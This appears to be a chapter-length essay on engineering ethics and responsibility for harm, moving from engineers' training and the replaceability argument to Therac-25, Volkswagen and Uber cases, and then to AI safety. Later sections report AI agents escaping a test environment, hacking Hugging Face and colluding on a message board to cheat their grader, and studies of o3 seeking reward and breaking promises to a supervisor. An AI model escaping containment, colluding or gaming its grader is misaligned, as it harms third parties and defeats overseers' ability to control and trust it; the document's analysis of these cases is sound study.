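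One of their results does favour a real effect. If concerned engineers simply remembered their training better, training at work should show a similar link, and it hardly does. This is only suggestive, because employers may send everyone to a course regardless of interest. An earlier survey by Goldenkoff and Davis (2022), *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals’ Reasoning*, can't settle the matter either, because it randomly assigned each of its 120 engineers one of four ethical dilemmas but did not randomly assign their training. A university could learn more by introducing the classes to randomly chosen groups of students and following them into work.

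Even good teaching may leave engineers unsure how to act. Cech and her colleagues interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at one American university. Most were worried about the dangers of AI, but the majority felt unprepared to deal with them at work. When asked about being equipped to respond, one student said, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" A teacher can answer that question only if employers have made someone responsible for hearing engineers' concerns.

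### Telling programmers that bias is their concern

An experiment can avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to take a class. For *‘It wasn’t me’*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) recruited 263 computer programmers in the United States through an online platform and randomly gave each programmer one of two short texts describing what "leading experts" supposedly agree on.

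In one text, programmers read that their role is mainly technical, that preventing bias is a job for other teams, companies and governments, and that fully autonomous systems will eventually be morally responsible for themselves. The researchers associate this text with technological determinism. In the other, which they associate with instrumentalism, the view that technology is a tool that people direct, programmers read that their role is also ethical and that they share responsibility for bias because people design these machines.

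The programmers then rated, from 1 to 7, nine statements about what they would do, such as taking corrective action to protect marginalised groups. The table gives the average ratings and the effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

| Programmers | Determinist text | Instrumentalist text | d |
|---|---|---|---|
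| All | 4.72 | 5.36 | 0.39 |
| More accepting of inequality between groups | 3.71 | 5.02 | 0.79 |
| Less accepting of it | 5.61 | 5.70 | 0.05 |

The overall effect was small to moderate by the usual conventions. It came almost entirely from programmers who were more accepting of inequality. The others were already inclined to correct bias, and the text barely affected them. The researchers split the programmers at the median score, 2.5 on a seven-point scale, so some people in the "more accepting" group still leaned towards equality.

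Román Almánzar and colleagues conclude that companies should encourage a sense of responsibility, and that the opposite message does damage. The experiment supports only part of this, because it had no group that read a neutral text and so can't show whether one text raised intentions or the other lowered them. The participants had also just read what experts think a programmer's duty is, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

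Neither text presents the STS account of mutual shaping. The determinist text is partly about the division of labour, and an engineer could accept that part without believing that technology follows its own path. The instrumentalist text mentions that companies and governments share responsibility, but not how social choices enter a design or how the design then changes society. The experiment therefore gives no basis for predicting whether reading about mutual shaping would make a programmer feel more or less responsible.

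Participants who read the instrumentalist text rated programmers as more capable of correcting bias than those who read the other text did (5.18 compared with 4.66), even though both texts claimed that programmers can't control fully autonomous systems. Engineers' sense of their own power is therefore fairly easy to change, at least for a few minutes. But they may not act differently, because ticking a box about speaking up for minorities in a five-minute survey carries no risk, while speaking up at work may delay a release and annoy a manager.

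### The replaceability argument

An engineer may know that a product will do harm, accept that this is her concern, and still think it pointless to refuse the work. Karwat (2019), in *Self-reflection for Activist Engineering*, asks why there are almost always engineers and companies willing to build harmful technologies, often knowing the consequences. Some engineers treat the same observation as an excuse:

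1. If I refuse, somebody else will do the work.
2. So my refusal will not prevent any harm.
3. I have a duty to refuse only if that would prevent some harm.
4. So I have no duty to refuse.

It is seldom certain that a company can replace an engineer who refuses to build a product. Suppose the product would injure 1,000 people and the company has a 90 per cent chance of replacing her. Her refusal still has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the product, so on average it spares 100 people. Even if the company replaces her, finding someone may take two months, and the delay prevents some harm.

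The second step may be true of each engineer alone but not of all of them together. If a project needs five specialists and only 20 people have the skill, the first 15 refusals don't stop it, because five people remain, but the sixteenth does. Each of the first 15 engineers could have correctly said that the company would replace her, but if they had all treated that as a reason not to refuse, the project would have gone ahead. Luegenbiehl and Davis's contract between professionals is meant for this kind of situation.

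The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the third step in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams thought that this did not settle what George should do, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Most people would agree in extreme cases, such as that of a hired killer who argues that his client would otherwise have used someone else.

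Yet George's friends have a point if he could slow the work down. Some people join AI companies for a similar reason, hoping to make dangerous systems safer than someone else in the job would. That can be a good reason, but anyone who wants the salary has a strong motive to believe it. An engineer who relies on it could write down what she expects to change by staying and check the list a year later.

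In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees tested the argument by signing a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Orr and Davis call the case an anomaly, because companies rarely respond so readily. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir. The employees had considerable power over what Google did, but much less over whether the military got the technology. The letter still succeeded for those who mainly wanted to keep their own company out of the business of war.

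### The letter of July 2026

Companies also make the replaceability argument when they say that a rival will build whatever they decline to build. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies addressed this problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

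The signatories wanted the option to pause or slow AI to exist if people came to need it, but they did not ask anybody to do so now, as Stan pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The letter is easy to mistake for a demand to slow down, and ABC7 ran CNN's report under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the 2026 letter, and its signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter is poor evidence that engineers can steer their employers, since many signatories were agreeing with their bosses and took less risk than Google's employees did in 2018. It is better evidence that powerful people inside AI companies think they can't slow down on their own.

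A letter can still help with such a problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each of the 20 specialists in the example decides based on what she expects from the others, so it helps if they all know who else is worried. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Another signatory, Edward Hughes, came close to the STS view. He quoted the historian Melvin Kranzberg's remark that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral, and argued that a slower pace would give people time to understand the ways many humans use these systems together.

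The number of signatures later rose from 1,134 to 1,171. The signatories asked the government to act but did not commit to anything themselves, such as refusing work if it failed to.

The automation that worried the signatories could also weaken engineers' position. AI companies have reason to listen to their engineers while replacements are scarce. If models take over more of the research, a company will need fewer people to agree to a project, and an engineer's refusal will be less of an obstacle. The garment workers' client gave up because a team kept putting the job off, but a manager with a capable coding agent might not have needed the team.

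## Who answers when many people, firms and machines contribute?

Suppose the manager had asked a coding agent to write the tracking software, and the client had used it to dismiss garment workers for resting. The client, the manager, the agent's developer and the agent would all have contributed to the dismissals. STS scholars are good at finding such contributors, and a long list of them often explains a harm better than a short one. But if the dismissed workers ask who is responsible, everyone on the list may blame someone else.

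### Many hands and learning machines

In a 1980 article about governments, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, he later wrote, that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the outcome. Thompson still thought individuals could be held responsible. He judged officials by what each had done, known and been free to refuse, and rejected the shortcuts of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

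The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), since many people build modular software. She described three more barriers to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability.

Often somebody was at fault but outsiders can't tell who, and better records would help. But sometimes nobody was careless. Suppose six teams each supply part of a hospital machine, each part has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing dangerously in a year, and any such failure can injure a patient. The machine then has almost a 6 per cent chance of a dangerous failure that year. If 1 per cent was a reasonable limit for each team, an investigator with complete records would find no careless team, only that nobody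 had the job of adding up the risks.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn make matters worse:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
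3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does as a result of learning.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Matthias overstates how much people must be able to predict about a machine to control it. Someone who releases a tiger in a park can predict that it may bite somebody, even without knowing whom. The developers of a learning machine may likewise foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. Matthias's argument still applies when even the kind of harm would have surprised a careful engineer, but that leaves a much smaller gap in blame than he claimed.

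### The Therac-25

The problem of many hands matters less to Davis because he starts with the person accepting responsibility. A committee member knows how she voted, even if the public doesn't. President Truman could say "The buck stops here" without knowing how each official had contributed to a decision.

His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays when she wanted an electron beam, then noticed the mistake and corrected it within seconds. The software did not register part of the correction, which left the machine wrongly set up. It gave the patient an overdose, but the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to frequent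 harmless faults, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine gave the patient a second overdose.

Nissenbaum's list of what went wrong includes at least two coding errors, a faulty microswitch, obscure error messages, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and, in at least two cases, negligence at the hospitals. The machine also had no hardware interlocks, which could have blocked a dangerous beam even when the software failed.

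Davis accepts that no single fault caused the accidents. Engineers build redundancy into their systems, so a disaster usually takes several failures. But he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. Six people who contributed to a disaster may each owe a full explanation of what they did.

People also disagree about what to call "the cause" of an accident. Davis tells a joke in which God says that Adam and Eve have only themselves to blame for the fall from grace. Eve replies that God should have explained the consequences better, and Adam asks what the tree was doing in the garden. After most accidents there are similar grounds for blaming the operator, the organisation and the design. Davis follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in thinking that which one we call the cause depends on why we are asking. A historian wants to understand the event, and a court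 wants to assign blame. Engineers, Davis says, mostly want to prevent the next accident, so they look for a cause they can fix.

AECL's engineers had a duty to investigate and report as soon as their machine seemed to be involved. This is Davis's best reply, because complexity is the reason an investigation is needed and so can't excuse the engineers from that duty.

Davis writes that AECL investigated and eventually issued a detailed analysis, but Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found in their 1993 study of the accidents that AECL had repeatedly told hospitals its machine could not have caused the injuries. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL's engineers suspected a microswitch, although they could not reproduce the fault. AECL modified the machine and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. After the later accidents in Tyler, Fritz Hager, the hospital's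 physicist, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 themselves, and they discovered that it depended on how fast she typed.

This is a serious problem for Davis's view, which relies on people taking responsibility, because patients were safe only once somebody outside the company had done the work. It doesn't refute him, since engineers can have a duty they fail to carry out.

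### Helplessness, ignorance and neutrality

Davis gives similar replies to three other excuses. In one, an engineer wants her company to adopt a more sustainable process but cannot persuade it, because the process would raise prices and competitors would not follow. Davis agrees that she can do little alone, but replies that engineers together can write a standard for the whole industry and ask insurers or governments to enforce it. This reply works well once the standard exists. Until then, she has a reason to campaign for one, but it is unclear who answers for the harm.

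An engineer on a large project may not know what her part will do in the finished product. Davis thinks she should try to find out, because that is part of doing the job well. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, she is not to blame for it, but she should still help explain it and prevent it from happening again. Davis does not discuss Matthias, but the same reasoning applies to learning machines, because engineers who could not have predicted what a model did can still examine its records afterwards.

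Davis also rejects the excuse that technology is neutral. He takes no position on technology in general, but argues that engineers' own products should carry values, because engineers exist to improve people's material lives. Good designers guard against foreseeable misuse, which is why scissors generally no longer have sharp tips. Engineers can also learn to foresee more kinds of misuse by following a product in use.

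None of these replies settles who should pay an injured patient or who deserves punishment. Engineers may care most about fixing the machine, but a family that has lost a parent's income needs money regardless of what the engineers learn.

Strict liability requires a company to compensate people harmed by its product even if the company was not at fault. Nissenbaum recommended it for defects in consumer software. It would also help people harmed by a learning machine in a way nobody could have predicted. If the company's engineers did nothing wrong, the victims would receive compensation but have nobody to blame, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Companies might respond by avoiding some useful products, a drawback that lawmakers have to weigh.

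### Volkswagen's software

Software can contribute to a harm without creating a gap in responsibility. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators made the fraud public in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars had the software.

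In *AI, Agency and Responsibility* (2019), Johnson and Verdicchio, who had earlier applied Bijker's ensemble to AI, analysed the Volkswagen fraud as a case of triadic agency, in which designers, users and an artefact bring something about together. The software had causal agency, because the fraud could not have happened without it, but only people had intentions. Car owners triggered the fraud whenever they drove, but they knew nothing about it, so responsibility belonged to the people at Volkswagen who wanted the cars to pass dishonestly. This is a good answer to the objection that giving machines causal agency must excuse the people involved.

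Finding those people still took a long time. In October 2015 Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that "a couple of software engineers" had done it, which left out most of the people later convicted. American courts sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. The company also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers.

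The case is easier than many because somebody intended the result. Johnson and Verdicchio extend it to imaginary, more autonomous AI, but a simple variation also shows how responsibility becomes harder to assign without that intent. Suppose engineers had asked a learning system to find engine settings that passed the test and used as little fuel as possible. The system might have learned, without being told to, to run the engine differently during the test than on the road. Nobody would have intended fraud, but the engineers would have asked for a passing score when they wanted a clean engine. They would be at fault if they knew that such systems tend to exploit tests and did not check the cars on the road.

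### The person nearest the machine

Horn blamed engineers, but when a system still has a human operator, the blame often falls on the operator instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the companies behind it, even though that person had only limited control.

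One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots put the aircraft into a stall. They made mistakes, but they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because automation normally flew the aircraft there. Elish chose a few striking accidents, so her work can't show how often blame falls this way, but investigators can learn from it what to look for.

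The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good test case. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second before acting, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to stop the car from braking at false alarms. Uber had also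 disabled Volvo's own emergency braking system while its software was driving.

A rough calculation shows how much these choices mattered. The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and, braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared, would have needed about 26 metres to stop. It was more than 100 metres away when its sensors first detected Herzberg. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 23 metres away, immediate firm braking would have reduced its speed at impact from about 40 miles an hour to about 15.

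The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had recently gone from two operators in each car to one. The board also mentioned Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

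Prosecutors charged Vasquez but no engineer or manager. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

This looks very much like a moral crumple zone, but Vasquez also bore some responsibility. Her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Elish's idea can still apply to someone partly at fault, because it suggests comparing her share of the control with her share of the punishment. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that seldom needs them, and Uber's managers decided how many people would watch, how long their shifts would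 be and whether anyone would check on them.

The positions in the debate over STS would divide responsibility for the death differently.

| Position | Who owes what |
|---|---|
| Professional view | Uber's engineers owe an investigation and a safer design, whoever was to blame. |
| Social shaping | Whoever chose the delay owes a justification to the people it put at risk, since it spared passengers sudden stops at pedestrians' expense. |
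| Sociotechnical ensemble | Engineers and managers answer for relying on one operator's attention without checking that it would hold. |
| Co-production | Uber and Arizona officials owe residents an account of how their streets became a test site. |

The idea of co-production also applies to the word "jaywalker". The historian Peter Norton describes how American motoring interests promoted the term in the 1910s and 1920s because they wanted people to see streets as places for cars. A century later, Uber's designers did not expect a pedestrian in the middle of the road, and the NTSB listed crossing there among the causes of Herzberg's death. The same social rule affected both the software and the judgement of the accident.

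The positions are compatible on most of these points. Davis could accept everything in the table, and Uber later removed the one-second delay and put a second operator back in each car. But none of the positions settles whether a manager should have stood trial. Prosecutors would have needed to show that a particular person knew of a serious risk and ignored it, or should have known of it. Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had emailed executives a warning about safety only days before the crash. An email like this helps solve the problem of many hands because it shows investigators who knew of the risk.

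### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, without an operator watching each one. The agents were in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but many got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the models to hack but, according to KQED, had not told them to leave the test environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that, according to Hugging Face, they accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test.

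Outside researchers, OpenAI and the state of California have since investigated the event, and their accounts closely match Feinberg's reasons for looking for a cause. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI to understand what the agents had done and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

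Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. They seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. This is close to the imaginary version of the Volkswagen case, in which a learning system looks for a way to pass and nobody has asked it to cheat.

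The investigators did not accept payment from OpenAI, and they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own inquiry. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also limited the request to events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt is open about these limits. Someone who read only this investigation would learn a lot about what the agents did, but very little about whether a manager should have stopped the test.

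In its first statement on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with outside advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which followed in August, aimed to find out why the safeguards had failed and to prevent a repeat. The main model involved was a research prototype that the company had not intended to release. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that the company considered the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments.

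OpenAI investigated and published faster than AECL did, and in doing so it did much of what Davis thinks engineers owe after a failure. The admission about warning signs also makes Matthias's argument hard to apply. People at OpenAI had reason to expect escapes, and that was enough foresight to decide whether to continue testing, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that agents would attack this particular company on this particular day.

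### What California claims

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with its models, and that the company's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as telling reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

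That remark points to a danger that Elish's cases did not include. When no human operator is close enough to blame, a company or the public may blame the machine. Stories about "rogue" agents encourage this, even when they describe the agents' actions accurately. An agent can't pay compensation or decide to postpone a test, so blaming it would protect the people and companies that can.

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", a standard placeholder for people or organisations that Bonta may identify later. He has not named any engineer. Suing the organisations lets him avoid much of the problem of many hands, because he doesn't have to show which employee ignored which warning. Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order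 it to change its practices and make it give up profits from them.

He is also asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each of the two named organisations, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers, the total would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests models may matter more to the company than a $400,000 penalty.

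OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. His reply is partly the argument from helplessness. If every laboratory has trouble containing its agents, an industry standard would be better than a lawsuit against one of them, and Pusateri said that OpenAI wanted to work towards such a standard. But a company has more warning of a danger when others face it too. OpenAI could also have paused its own test without its competitors' agreement.

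Individual engineers at OpenAI are in a different position from the company. Davis holds that employees should be ready to account for what their employer does, and to accept some blame when it is at fault, because they are free to leave. He cites the rule in the American Institute of Electrical Engineers' 1912 code that engineers should sever their connection with an enterprise of questionable character. Davis's standard is reasonable for people who knew about the escapes and said nothing, but harsh on someone who raised the alarm and stayed to fix the problem. It would also be unjust for the company to later present the employee who started the test as the main cause.

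The sharpest dispute is over how much OpenAI must report, and to whom. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. He also accuses it of withholding detailed information from his office, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. Davis's duty to investigate and report is a little vague here. Engineers might satisfy it by telling their managers, and the managers by publishing only the incidents they consider important, but owners of other internet-connected computers would have good reason to want to know about the rest.

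The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal by METR that would make the duty more definite. AI companies would log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review those investigations. It matters who decides what investigators may examine. After the death in Tempe, the NTSB could look at the operator, the software, the company and the state because none of them had set the limits of its inquiry, whereas METR and Redwood had to agree the limits of theirs with OpenAI.

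## Does AI safety belong to the model or to the whole system?

After the Hugging Face break-in, an engineer who wanted to prevent another could have tried to change the agents that left their test environment or the company that had missed earlier escapes. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes a similar public dispute. Some people blame careless security and testing, while the laboratories mostly see models that may soon escape their makers' control.

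An AI safety engineer's job depends on whether safety is a property of the model or of the whole system. In the first case, the job is to train and test better models. In the second, much of the job concerns workplaces, rules and budgets, and many safety researchers are working on only part of the problem.

### Losses, hazards and controls

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety belongs to the whole system. Their title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), in which Ralph Nader attacked carmakers for blaming drivers and roads for injuries that better cars could have prevented. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for a classifier, equal to the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Kroll and colleagues argue that no such score, however high, can show that a system is safe.

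They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, did much to develop. Its practitioners first list the losses they want to rule out, such as a death or the destruction of customers' records. Then they look for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. If a coding agent has permission to delete a firm's database and nobody has made a recent backup, that is a hazard even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

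The firm could add controls, such as a nightly backup and a rule that an employee must approve deletions. Giving the agent only a copy of the database would be better, because this removes the hazard and doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. Leveson's STAMP method applies the same analysis to the organisation. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. If nobody tells a manager that the backups have been failing, the diagram shows that this feedback is missing.

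Analysts have to study the whole system because accidents can happen when no component has failed. Suppose an agent, as instructed, changes a shop's program to record prices in pence instead of pounds. Another program, which also works as specified, reads the 500 recorded for a £5 item as £500 and charges the customer a hundred times too much. Both programs pass their own tests. Safety is emergent in the sense that it depends on how the parts interact, so it can't be established by examining each part separately.

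Kroll and colleagues therefore classify most AI safety research as work on components. Alignment, benchmarks, filters and training against malicious inputs can all make a model more reliable. They consider this work necessary but insufficient, and they object when companies present it as proof of safety.

A better component can even make a system worse. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of its changes and a human reviewer catches 80 per cent of those mistakes, so 1 per cent of changes are released with a serious mistake. The developer then improves the agent, reducing its rate of serious mistakes to 2 per cent. The reviewer now seldom finds anything, stops reading closely and catches only 30 per cent of them, so the share of changes released with a serious mistake rises to 1.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but psychologists have known since the 1980s that people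 who supervise automation tend to become complacent.

### Two lessons from disasters

Kroll and colleagues list six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters. One is that safe components don't guarantee a safe system, and their main case is the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. The operators insisted they had followed procedure. According to Kroll and colleagues, investigators found no particular component that had failed. The accident came from interactions between parts that were working as their designers had imagined. Engineers had also altered the reactor's control rods without keeping adequate records.

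It is debatable whether any component failed at Chernobyl. International investigators at first put most of the blame on the operators, and gave more weight to the reactor's design only in 1992. The control rods had graphite ends that could briefly speed up the reaction as the rods entered the core. Many people would call such rods faulty even if they met their specification. "No component failed" can therefore mean that every part met its specification or that every part was well designed. Real accidents that fit the first meaning are much easier to find, but it is still the one that matters for benchmarks, because a benchmark is a kind of specification.

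Another lesson is that organisations can ignore warnings because nobody wants to hear bad news. When a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, the department changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its depositors started the run that destroyed it. At Meta, the chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls' mental health.

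These histories show how a warning can fail to change a decision, but they are weak evidence of how often that leads to disaster. Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had already failed, and plenty of others probably discourage bad news for decades without collapsing. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that although an accident proves something was wrong, an organisation without accidents may still have problems.

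Kroll and colleagues' example of success, site reliability engineering at large internet companies, is more useful to an engineer. Site reliability engineers agree with managers in advance on how much failure a service may have. If the target is 99.9 per cent availability, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up this "error budget", the company delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately awkward. The budget works because managers commit to it before they know which launch it will delay, and because customers notice when a website is down. Customers may never notice that an AI system has wronged somebody else, so Kroll and colleagues expect regulators will sometimes have to apply the pressure that customers don't.

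### What a model learns from its grader

Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people in a system act in good faith, on the information they have. This is sensible when investigating an accident, but it isn't obvious that engineers can assume anything similar about an AI model. Unlike a bolt, a model trained on its inspectors' scores might get better at hiding its flaws as inspections become stricter.

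In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program called a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers hope the model will learn to do the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

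Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found a way to tell whether a model is seeking reward. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and office memos. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy writes in the style it was told the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward.

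The documents had to describe a party whose preference differed from the grader's. In early trials, the researchers had described only one party's preference, and the models sometimes inferred that other parties shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

The researchers measured the result as a gap in log-odds:

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

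R₁ is the share of answers in which the model does something when the grader favours it and the rival opposes it. R₂ is the share when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the rival. Log-odds are useful because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further.

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the two parties in the documents were, for example, users and European law. This comparison is the strongest part of the study, because a model that had only become better at remembering documents should have shifted in both cases.

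They also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version could be fairly honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A customer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might reasonably have trusted it.

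These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also don't show how the released version of o3 behaves, because OpenAI gave that model safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on an unfamiliar model may mean only that the documents didn't work properly. Even so, vigji's result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

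### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Other researchers are trying to explain how such a habit spreads. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, propose a mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They want to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common, because people have so far argued about this mostly in words. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach and borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form the equation is

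change in a trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more.

Suppose a model guesses what the tests will check in 30 per cent of its attempts at a programming task. Those attempts pass 80 per cent of the time, and the rest pass 60 per cent. The covariance between guessing and reward is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.042. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.66 gives a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of guessing attempts, to 36 per cent. If nothing else changes, the share reaches 88 per cent after ten rounds. Guessing spreads because it goes along with passing the tests, which the grader rewards, even though the grader doesn't reward guessing itself.

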